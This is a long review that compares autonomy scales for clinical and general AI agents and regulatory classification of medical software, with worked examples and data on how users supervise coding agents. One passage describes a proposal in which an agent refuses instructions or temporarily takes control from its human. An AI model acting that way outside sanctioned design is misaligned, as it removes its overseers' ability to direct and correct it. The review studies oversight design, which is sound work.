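Level 3 here is close to SAE's Level 3, but the definition doesn't specify who notices that a patient has crossed the threshold. If a clinician has to spot it on a dashboard, she is supervising the system, as a driver does at SAE's Level 2.

PHTI also treats the levels as a progression, and says that realising the full value of AI requires moving towards Levels 3 and 4. SAE's committee refused to draw that conclusion about cars. PHTI's evidence for moving to higher levels is weaker than the report's tone suggests. It cites randomised trials of Level 1 and 2 tools as part of the growing support for Levels 3 and 4, but a clinician still made or approved the decisions in those trials, so they cannot show what would have happened without one. For Level 3, PHTI cites pilots of autonomous coaching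 programmes, which led to lower blood pressure. It describes Level 4 as hypothetical.

### What the software may do

A hospital could also set aside who is responsible and look at which actions the software may take. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) did this for medical language models in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*. They wanted to match each level with the evidence it requires, because a high exam score is weak evidence that a model can safely prepare an order.

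- **L0, inform:** the model explains what an MRI scan is, without advice about any particular patient. Evaluators check accuracy, completeness and readability.
- **L1, transform and aggregate:** it extracts a medication list from a discharge note or gathers evidence from several documents. Evaluators check that it has left out no key facts and that its statements rest on the sources it retrieved.
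- **L2, decision support:** it recommends whether an MRI is appropriate for this patient, but takes no action. Evaluators judge the steps of its reasoning as well as the answer. They also check whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and how often it breaks guidelines or overlooks a reason not to give a treatment.
- **L3, agents under human supervision:** it assembles earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician's signature. Evaluators check whether it completes the whole task under supervision and whether every command it sends to the record system matches the clinical intent. The log must also show which data, tools and approvals led to each action.

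Each level inherits the problems of the levels below it. An L3 agent that drafts a faultless order from a wrong medication list has failed at L1. L3 also adds new failures, since an agent may reason correctly and then send a malformed command. Ye and colleagues report that many actions failed for this reason in recent tests on health records. They also want models at every level to act only when the risk of error is low enough.

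PHTI also links the evidence a tool needs to its level of autonomy. It suggests that reviewers of an assistive tool might look back over its past recommendations and judge whether they were appropriate. A tool that starts treatment by itself may need monitoring while it is in use, with explicit minimum safety standards.

Ye and colleagues' levels count up from zero, as SAE's do, but they rise as the software gains access to the hospital's systems, whereas SAE's rise as the human does less of the driving. A clinician must review the output at both L2 and L3. At L2 she must also turn the recommendation into an order herself, which takes time and can introduce copying errors. At L3 the order is ready for her to sign. Ye and colleagues foresee agents that carry out low-risk steps under a standing policy, without a signature each time, but they don't assign these agents a level.

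*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) grades software on five dimensions: its ability to act by itself, the authority that clinicians delegate to it, human oversight, operating limits and clinical risk. Level 0 has no AI. Level 1 software marks up an X-ray, and Level 2 software recommends a treatment that the dentist must approve. Software first acts at Level 3. For example, a robot guides an implant procedure along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist supervises and can interrupt it. Level 4 software runs a workflow of many steps and refers exceptions to a clinician. Level 5 software would examine, decide and treat with minimal human involvement during care, perhaps in a mobile unit for remote areas.

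Of the medical scales, Shujaat's adapts SAE's operating limits most carefully. Shujaat turns them into a "clinical operating domain", which covers the setting, the available equipment, the type of patient, the procedure, the reasons not to treat and the period during which a step can still be reversed. J3016 has no equivalent of the last item. A dentist can change a plan for plastic aligners but cannot put back bone that a drill has removed. Shujaat also classifies each function separately, much as SAE classifies features rather than cars.

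The level numbers differ from SAE's. A dentist who watches the robot and stands ready to stop it has the same role as a supervising driver at SAE Level 2. The mobile unit at Level 5 has tight operating limits, so it would be Level 4 on SAE's scale. A system can also rate high on one of the five dimensions and low on another, as Shujaat acknowledges. For example, software could have wide authority over a harmless task, and the level definitions include no rule for which dimension would then determine its level.

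### Stages, kinds and skills in therapy

Therapy is mostly talk, so whether a system may place orders or guide a drill does little to distinguish one therapy system from another. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed three stages and illustrated them with a structured treatment for insomnia.

At the assistive stage, the software might ask the patient for the past week's sleep diary, which shortens an otherwise traditional session. At the collaborative stage, it summarises the diary and writes a new sleep schedule, which the therapist reviews and tailors before discussing it with the patient. At the fully autonomous stage, it delivers the whole course over several sessions without the therapist's tailoring or initial oversight.

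The stages combine a measure of who leads and who checks with a measure of how much of the treatment the software covers, from concrete tasks such as planning activities to open-ended questioning. A system can be high on one and low on the other. Woebot, a chatbot for depression that used lines written by people, talked to patients directly but had a limited repertoire, so it is hard to place on a scale that reserves unsupervised work for software with a full range of clinical skills.

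Stade and colleagues compare each stage to driving technology. Their examples for the assistive stage are automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, which are both Level 0 features on the SAE scale. For the collaborative stage, they use adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which belong to Levels 1 and 2. Their example for the fully autonomous stage is a car that drives without human oversight, as at Levels 4 and 5.

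Stade and colleagues' account has no equivalent of SAE's Level 3. The gap is awkward because a clinician on call for emergencies is an obvious arrangement for a therapy chatbot, and PHTI lists escalation to a clinician among the safeguards for such products. The closest case is a chatbot that runs a structured programme while a provider monitors the conversation and takes control as needed, but the provider has to keep watching, which Level 3 does not require of a driver.

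Stade and colleagues expected structured treatments, such as insomnia therapy, to be ready for automation sooner than highly flexible ones, so a stage applies to a particular treatment rather than to therapy as a whole. They left open whether full automation is an appropriate goal and thought assistive or collaborative systems might be more suitable in the short and medium term.

*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by what they automate. The University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* describes four categories. In Category A, people write the content and a chatbot delivers it by following a decision tree. In Category B, software evaluates therapists' sessions and gives them feedback. In Category C, the software suggests interventions or phrasing to a therapist, who delivers the care. In Category D,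 the software talks with the patient and generates its own responses.

Category B reverses the usual roles, with the software checking the human, much as Super Cruise's camera checks the driver. Clinics may well want such a tool, but a scale based only on how much treatment the machine takes over would leave it out. Imel has a commercial interest here because he co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI-based quality-improvement programmes for behavioural health services.

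Vivek Srikumar, one of the co-authors, told the University of Utah that the categories could be compared to levels of driver assistance, with an AI therapist at the extreme end, like a self-driving car. The comparison reflects the rising risk across the categories but not how closely systems are supervised. A Category A chatbot may talk to patients overnight without supervision, and Category D includes both supervised and unsupervised systems. *The Therabot Is In*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, lists the availability of human backup as a separate factor to weigh, together with clinical risk, the evidence and the complexity of the judgement.

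Schuster and colleagues object to the comparison with driving automation and rank systems by skill. Their five levels depend largely on how long a system can keep a treatment coherent.

- **Level 1, knowledge:** it answers test questions and explains psychological concepts.
- **Level 2, elementary:** it carries out a technique such as Socratic questioning and stays consistent through one session.
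- **Level 3, integration:** it connects sessions over several weeks and forms a basic picture of the case, but needs continuous human oversight or works only within tight limits.
- **Level 4, saturation:** it handles most of a standard treatment over months and calls on a human for crises and unusual cases.
- **Level 5, mastery:** it could treat almost all cases, including rare and extreme ones. Schuster and colleagues consider this purely hypothetical with current technology.

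These descriptions base supervision on skill, so the level indicates how much supervision a system needs. A developer can still release a Level 2 chatbot to the public with nobody overseeing it. A therapy chatbot that cannot remember last week's session has not reached Schuster and colleagues' Level 3, whatever its maker intended. SAE takes nearly the opposite approach, in which the designer's intention determines the level.

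Skill has the advantage that outsiders can test it, but they would need long simulated treatments to do so. Most existing therapy benchmarks are still static or short, although Schuster and colleagues list one from 2026, PsychEval, that covers several sessions.

### Levels for legal reasoning

Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, borrowed heavily from J3016, but his framework differs greatly from it. He quotes the 2018 definitions of all six levels, starts his own scale at zero and rules out fractional levels such as "Level 2.5". He hoped a shared scale would expose vendors who exaggerate what their products can do.

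His seven levels use more than one criterion. Levels 0 to 3 differ in technology: paper files, then word processing and online documents, then plain-language search and case prediction, then systems that reason about the law to some extent. Levels 4 and 5 differ in breadth, from autonomy in one field of law to autonomy in all of them. Level 6 is for reasoning beyond human ability, while SAE has no equivalent level for cars that drive better than people. None of the definitions specifies whether a lawyer has to review the output.

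Eliot says that a discussion of autonomy should avoid particular techniques because techniques change, but he uses machine learning as an example at both Level 2, where it predicts cases, and Level 3, where it performs legal reasoning. He admits that he has no precise boundary between the lower levels and relies on a "reasonableness test", although he expects vendors to push for the higher level. This is a serious weakness in a scale meant to catch exaggeration.

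Level 4 adapts SAE's operating limits to law, setting them by field, such as bankruptcy or immigration, or by task, such as legal research. Lawyers have no agreed list of fields, and Eliot points out that someone could define a field so narrowly that autonomy within it would be trivial. A vendor of legal software could address this as SAE does, by stating the limits along with the level.

A chatbot that tells tenants how to answer an eviction notice would be a legal counterpart to the symptom chatbot. On Eliot's scale, it would be Level 3 or 4, depending on how well it reasons about housing law. Its level would be the same whether a lawyer checked every answer or the tenant relied on the chatbot alone.

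### The four test systems compared

The table applies seven of the scales to the four test systems. The dentistry row is based on hypothetical dental versions of these systems, such as a chatbot that advises on toothache.

| Scale | Drafting tool | Symptom chatbot | Therapy chatbot | Prescription agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, 0–4 | 1 | 1 if the patient counts as the decision-maker, otherwise 4 | 3 with a human on call, otherwise 4 | 3 with a human on call, otherwise 4 |
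| Ye and colleagues, L0–L3 | L3 | L2 by its output, but without the required clinician | L2 by its output, but without the required clinician | Beyond L3 |
| PHTI, 1–4 | 2, if the reply concerns medication | Does not prescribe | Does not prescribe | 3 if safety thresholds bring in a clinician, otherwise 4 |
| Shujaat, L0–L5 | L2 | L2 by its output, L5 by its oversight | No dental version | L4 if it refers exceptions, L5 with later audit only |
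| Stade and colleagues, three stages | Collaborative | Not therapy | Fully autonomous if it delivers a full course | Not therapy |
| Imel and colleagues, A–D | C | Not therapy | A if scripted, D if it generates its replies | Not therapy |
| Schuster and colleagues, 1–5 | Depends on its skill in therapy | Not therapy | 2 to 4, depending on how long it stays coherent | Not therapy |

Changing one fact at a time shows which criterion causes each disagreement. The drafting tool is near the bottom of Festor and colleagues' scale because the clinician makes the final decision, and at the top of Ye and colleagues' scale because it prepares a message for her to release. If it lost its connection to the messaging system and she had to copy its text into a reply herself, it would drop to L2 on Ye and colleagues' scale, but its level on Festor and colleagues' scale and PHTI's scale would not change.

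If the clinic instead let the tool send its replies without her approval, the tool's level would rise from 1 to 3 or 4 on Festor and colleagues' scale, and from 2 to 3 or 4 on PHTI's if the replies changed doses. Ye and colleagues' scale would have no level for the tool, since L3 requires a clinician's signature. Schuster and colleagues' rating would not change in either case, because the tool would be no more skilled.

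The symptom chatbot's level on Festor and colleagues' scale depends on who counts as the "human". They wrote the scale for hospitals, where a clinician receives the suggestions. If a patient can fill that role, the chatbot only makes suggestions and is Level 1. If the role requires someone able to judge the advice, nobody fills it, and "This can wait" is a decision without backup, as at Level 4. Ye and colleagues' L2 matches what the chatbot produces but assumes that a clinician will review it. A developer could bring the chatbot down to L0 by limiting it to general explanations, but a disclaimer alone would not be enough if the chatbot still gave personal advice.

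Scales for therapy chatbots differ in whether they measure supervision, authorship or skill. A chatbot that generates its own replies and conducts a sensible session, but remembers nothing the next day and has no clinician on call, would be Level 4 for Festor and colleagues, Category D for Imel and colleagues and only Level 2 for Schuster and colleagues. It fits none of Stade and colleagues' stages well, because it works alone but cannot deliver a full course of therapy. If psychologists scripted its replies, it would move to Imel and colleagues' Category A, though its supervision would be the same. A better memory could raise its level for Schuster and colleagues without changing its Festor or Imel rating. PHTI sorts mental health chatbots by purpose rather than by numbered level, into general-purpose models, wellness tools and clinical-grade psychotherapy.

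The scales that cover the prescription agent mostly place it near the top, and the remaining differences concern who is available when something goes wrong. A high rating could still overstate how much the agent decides, because PHTI's examples at Levels 3 and 4 start drugs or change doses, whereas this agent only renews prescriptions.

### What "Level 3" means

Level 3 allows more autonomy on PHTI's scale than on Ye and colleagues'. If a patient's blood pressure stays too high, an L3 agent on Ye and colleagues' scale looks up the record, drafts an order for a higher dose and queues it for review. A clinician must approve this and every other action before it happens. A Level 3 system on PHTI's scale tells the patient to take the higher dose, and a clinician intervenes only if the patient crosses a safety threshold. Ye and colleagues' L3 corresponds to PHTI's Level 2.

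Level 3 has further meanings on other scales. On Shujaat's, the dentist watches the software act and can interrupt it. For Schuster and colleagues, Level 3 means coherence over several weeks of therapy, and for Eliot it means software that performs some legal reasoning. Eliot also quotes a 2017 scale for medical robots by Yang and colleagues, on which a Level 3 robot generates strategies and a human selects or approves one. The definitions by Festor and colleagues and by Bitterman and colleagues are closest to SAE's, because a human serves as backup.

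The confusion could lead a hospital to mistake a favourable evaluation of an L3 drafting agent for evidence that supports buying a "Level 3" prescribing system. The evaluation would have measured the agent together with the clinician who signs its drafts, but the prescribing system would operate without a clinician's signature.

### Whether raters would agree

A scale is of little use to a regulator or buyer if two careful people give the same product different levels. None of these papers appears to report a test in which several people independently classified the same systems, although someone may have run one elsewhere. Shujaat states that the dentistry framework has not been empirically validated or put through a formal consensus process. Eliot suggests that a standards body might one day define the levels in detail and judge vendors' claims.

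Researchers could run such a test cheaply. They would write descriptions of, say, 100 products, ask two people to assign levels without conferring, and count how often they agree. Some agreement will occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most when nearly all products are at the same level. Suppose two raters each put 95 of 100 products at Level 2 and 5 at Level 3, but they choose entirely different products for Level 3. They agree on 90 products, all of them at Level 2. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

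Ye and colleagues mention the same effect in clinicians' grading of a model's answers, where kappa can look low even when raw agreement is high. The problem would probably arise here too, because PHTI places most commercially available products at Level 1 or 2. A useful test would need enough products at each level, and researchers would have to report both kappa and raw agreement.

Researchers would also have to control what the descriptions contain. Several entries in the table depend on whether a clinician is on call, which a product's marketing may leave out. Without that fact, raters would disagree even if the definitions were perfect. They could also disagree about Eliot's Levels 2 and 3 even if they knew everything about a product, because the boundary between those levels is vague. Pairs of descriptions that differ in a single fact, such as whether anyone has to approve the output,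 would help researchers tell these two problems apart.

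## Autonomy scales for AI agents in general

Researchers outside medicine have proposed autonomy scales for all kinds of AI agents, from coding assistants to self-driving cars. A hospital could use one of these instead of choosing among scales for dentistry, drug dosing and therapy. Several of these general scales adapt J3016's driving levels, but numbered levels of automation began decades earlier in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

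### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could control underwater vehicles, with their sensors and mechanical arms, from a distance. They set out ten ways to divide decisions between an operator and a computer. They meant these as design options, and thought a completely autonomous solution unlikely. Their table fills three pages, so later writers usually condense it, as did a speaker at GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft. In short form, the levels are:

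1. The human does the whole task.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human chooses whether to perform it.
5. The computer performs the action if the human approves.
6. The computer performs the action unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and always reports what it did.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the human asks.
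9. The computer acts and reports only if it judges that the human should know.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

Levels 7 to 10 differ mostly in what the human finds out afterwards. This plays no part in SAE's levels, but it matters for audits. A pharmacist can check the prescription agent's renewals only if she can find out about them, and at Level 9 the software would choose what she sees.

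Level 6 falls between reviewing an action beforehand and auditing it afterward. The prescription agent could hold each renewal for two hours and then issue it unless a pharmacist objected. The drawback is that a renewal goes out even if the pharmacist never looked at it.

The ten levels have no equivalent of SAE's fallback. None of them covers what happens when the computer cannot continue, so a chatbot that works alone but calls a clinician in a crisis does not clearly fit any level.

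Sheridan later helped to split the scale up. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer chooses a level of automation for each function, so a system has four levels instead of one. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, a clinician with a drafting tool writes less but has to compare each draft with what she knows about the patient.

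### Levels named after roles

Most of the recent scales return to a single series of levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. A program that can only do arithmetic may run unsupervised, while a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. They describe how one agent would handle the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at five levels, each named after the user's role.

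| Level and user's role | Division of work | Controls the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on demand | Planning by the user; a request or approval before the agent acts |
| 2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit or take over the agent's work | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
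| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond simple approvals |
| 4, approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, faces a high risk or needs approval | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions that the user can set |
| 5, observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its activity logs | An emergency off switch |

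The list of controls is an advantage over scales that only describe roles, because a buyer can check whether a product has them. For example, if the maker of a therapy chatbot describes the supervising psychologist as a collaborator, she should be able to take over the conversation. At Level 3, the user may have no such control and can only ask for changes. This differs from SAE's Level 3, where the human takes the wheel.

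The scale is harder to apply when the person who uses an agent is not the person who supervises it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a prescription renewal that may be the patient, but the pharmacist who handles difficult cases acts as the approver. The symptom chatbot fits Level 1 because it answers only when a patient asks and leaves the patient to act. Feng and colleagues recommend that level for high-stakes work that takes expertise, but they assume the user has that expertise, which a patient with chest pain usually lacks. The user may also be another program. In one of their examples, a general chatbot becomes the user of a specialised agent when it passes on a medical question, so a hospital could not assume that an "approver" is a person.

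Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, though a minor update might be approved quickly. Under J3016, by contrast, the manufacturer decides the level.

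An autonomy certificate would not be a safety rating. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that first needs a simple approval from the user. The Level 4 agent would look safer in a test of what agents can do unaided, but the risks are similar if the user just approves.

They suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is Level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the tester gives approvals, as at Level 4, then feedback, as at Level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help it needs to do so determines its level.

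This procedure partly measures skill, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A therapy chatbot that often replies badly would miss the threshold in the first round and could not be Level 5, even if it never involves a clinician. The certifier would also have to examine what the agent's design lets a human do.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, also separate autonomy from capability, but they name the levels after the AI's role:

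- **Level 0, no AI:** people do everything.
- **Level 1, tool:** AI handles routine subtasks, like a grammar checker.
- **Level 2, consultant:** AI does a substantial part of the work, but only when a person calls on it, for example to summarise documents.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals.
- **Level 4, expert:** AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks.
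- **Level 5, agent:** AI is fully autonomous.

Better performance makes the higher levels possible but does not by itself make them the right choice. Morris and colleagues note that even when Level 5 cars are widely available, people may still want a car with no automation for driving lessons and tests. They also link the levels to different dangers, such as too much trust in an AI acting as a consultant and one-sided emotional attachment to one acting as a collaborator. Too much trust is a plausible worry for the symptom chatbot, and attachment for the therapy chatbot. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants, their example of Level 5, as "not yet unlocked". Two years later Feng and colleagues named existing research systems as examples of the top level of their own scale.

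The two scales use some of the same words for opposite parties. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. A hospital offered a "consultant-level" agent might expect software that waits for questions but receive software that does most of the work and asks the staff for advice.

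### Adapting the driving levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, follow SAE more closely. Their levels run from A.0 to A.5 and replace the driver with a "principal", the person, group or occasionally other AI that directs the agent. At A.2, the agent can do a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control, much like SAE's Level 2. At A.3, it does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do every task in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for other circumstances. At A.5, it needs no oversight. They consider A.5 a desirable goal only if the agent's capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with human aims, and its effects are contained.

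Unlike SAE's Level 4, A.4 does not require a system to be able to reach a safe state without human help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's cars A.4, which matches their SAE level. But a therapy chatbot that works alone in ordinary conversations and hands every crisis to an on-call clinician also fits A.4, although it relies on a human as a Level 3 car does. Someone who equated A.4 with SAE's Level 4 might conclude that the chatbot needed no clinician on call.

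*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) keeps the handover at Level 3. Its example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. The therapy chatbot would be Level 3 on this scale and A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, though both scales come from the driving levels. Mirsky also considers when an agent should refuse an instruction, as a guide dog does when its handler tries to step in front of a car. At Level 3 she imagines an agent that temporarily takes control from the human, the reverse of what happens in a car. None of the other scales would show whether the prescription agent may refuse a doctor's order to renew a dangerous drug.

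### One number or a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI agents by grading four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reached only through people. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals the agent has to balance. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

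| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both have autonomy level A.3, but AlphaGo can only affect a game, while Claude can operate a computer. A regulator who saw only the autonomy level would have no reason to treat them differently.

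Two of the test systems, the drafting tool and the symptom chatbot, are also both Level 2 on the scale from Morris and colleagues, because each does substantial work when a person calls on it, but they differ on the four functions from Parasuraman and colleagues. The table's entries for the drafting tool describe one that can read the patient's record and sends a reply once the clinician approves it.

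| Function | Drafting tool | Symptom chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: reads the message and the record | Low: asks questions, but the patient supplies the facts |
| Analysing it | High | High |
| Deciding | Medium: proposes a reply, and the clinician decides | Medium: proposes a course of action, and the patient decides |
| Acting | Medium: sends the approved reply | None: the patient acts |

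A hospital would check whether the drafting tool had read the right parts of the record, and whether the symptom chatbot had asked about the right symptoms. But the four functions omit an important difference, because "medium" in the row for deciding covers both a clinician who can judge the proposal and a patient who may not be able to.

Data on agents in use also suggest that autonomy and risk are separate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score nearly a million actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 on both. Retrieving medical records on request averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. If supervision increased only with autonomy, the reminders would be supervised more closely than the record retrieval.

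The case for a single number is mostly practical, since people can remember it, use it to compare products and write it into rules. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite the SAE levels to show that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. China's safety standard for automated cars is one example of such regulation. A profile with several entries also needs a rule for what to do when the entries conflict.

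Profiles also give raters more chances to disagree. If two raters agree on any one dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they would agree on a whole four-part profile about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and on a twelve-part profile about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). But they would know which dimension they disagreed about, whereas a single number can hide the reason.

Several proposals from 2026 keep an autonomy level but add other information to it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines five tiers, adapted from SAE and similar schemes, by what the agent does and who or what provides the fallback. Three more axes cover where the agent may work, what it may do and what contains it. Six further entries include the sensitivity of its data and the range of people it affects. A vendor's claim about an agent's level is not enough to classify it.

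*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs the five user roles with a second scale for the agent's operational reach. The second scale covers whether an action can be undone, because that depends on the action and not on who authorised it. For example, a doctor's approval does not make a wrong prescription easier to reverse once the patient has taken the drug. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one level for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy it is allowed, with the capability level informing the autonomy level but not determining it.

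The level can also vary from task to task. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants a level for one class of task at a time, based on evidence, and withdraws it automatically if performance declines, for example after a model upgrade. A clinic could use the same method to let an agent renew prescriptions for one drug without approval while a pharmacist still approved renewals for another. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning about care from acting safely on a patient, and calls for different responses to a confident reading of an image, a doubtful triage recommendation and an uncertain movement.

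A scale built from several properties can leave gaps between its levels. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as dependent on the task, the context and how people and software work together. It considers four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, split it into subtasks, start new tasks and reorganise the collaboration. Each kind can be present or absent, which allows 16 combinations, but the paper's five levels cover only four of these, since the lowest two levels both have no authority. Suppose the prescription agent follows a fixed protocol but starts a renewal by itself when a patient's supply runs low. It can carry out and start tasks but not split them up, so it falls between the third and fourth levels.

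Summarizing an agent's profile as a single number requires a rule for combining the entries. The 2024 scale for research agents in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* uses the lowest entry, so an agent with Level 3 skills in experiments but Level 2 skills in reasoning and forming hypotheses is rated Level 2. Liu and colleagues use the highest. They score twelve risk dimensions from 1 to 3 and record the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale, then place the agent in the high-risk tier if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at Level 5. Each rule suits its purpose, because one weak skill can spoil an experiment and one serious danger is enough to cause harm.

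Taking the highest score does not help much in medicine, however. Liu and colleagues give a 3 to any agent that handles regulated data, and another 3 to one whose errors could affect the public. Patient records are regulated data in many countries, so the drafting tool and the prescription agent would both be high-risk. The symptom and therapy chatbots would also be high-risk because they serve the public. A hospital could take the tier as a reason to be careful with all four, but the twelve separate scores would be more useful for deciding what to watch in each.

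A single number is therefore enough to state which agents a rule covers, if it is clearly defined. To decide how to supervise a particular agent, a hospital also needs to know at least the task, the qualifications of the human in each role and whether anyone can undo the action.

### How people supervise agents in use

All of these scales describe how an agent is meant to be used, which may differ from how people use it. The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In early 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

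More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, which would be something like a driver's supervision at SAE Level 2. That interpretation is reasonable, but the interruptions don't show how closely users were watching the rest of the time.

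By summer, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who did see the prompts approved 97% of them, so approval may have become a formality, but they rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. The check blocks risky actions, and the software goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

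A user who approves prompts without reading them keeps the assigned role but doesn't perform it, like a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep. Turning the prompts off changes the role itself, because the agent no longer needs approval. This moves the agent up Feng and colleagues' scale, even though its model and tools are the same. A certificate would therefore have to cover the settings that users can change, or it would soon be wrong.

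Users also change roles within a session. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the time it offered a choice between approaches, which makes the user a consultant, and 11% of the time it asked for approval or confirmation, which makes the user an approver. Users may not recognise these changes. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

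Anthropic has less detailed data on other companies' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether someone later reviewed the work in a customer's own system.

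Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Programmers can often test code before they use it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Clinicians cannot test a reply to a patient this way, so the figures are a weak guide to how closely they would supervise a drafting tool. A hospital could measure this from its own logs by counting how many drafts clinicians edited, rejected or sent unchanged, and how long each draft was open before it was sent.

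## How regulators and payers classify clinical software

Unlike researchers' autonomy scales, which are not binding, an official classification can determine whether a developer needs permission to sell a product, how much evidence it has to supply and whether a doctor can bill for using it. Most official schemes sort products by the harm an error could cause, by whether a professional can check the basis of a recommendation, or by who draws the clinical conclusion. They rarely measure how much of the work the software does.

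### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Software as a Medical Device* in September 2014. It sets out a grid for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. One axis is the seriousness of the patient's condition, and the other is how people will use the software's output.

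Software "informs" clinical management if it gathers information or lists options and nobody acts on the output immediately. It "drives" management if the output guides the next test or treatment, as triage does. It "treats or diagnoses" if the output leads to immediate or near-term action.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid an unnecessary procedure such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. Other conditions are non-serious.

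| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on health. To find the category in the grid, seriousness and influence are each scored from 1 to 3, and 2 is subtracted from their sum, with a minimum result of 1. The two scales therefore count equally, so software that treats a trivial condition is in Category II, as is software that only informs doctors about a deadly condition.

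The grid doesn't account for whether a human approves the software's output. A diagnosis that a doctor reads and acts on within the hour falls in the same column as one that a machine acts on alone. But IMDRF does consider who the user is. If laypeople use software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical, which raises the category by one. This rule matters for symptom and therapy chatbots, whose users may have nobody else to ask.

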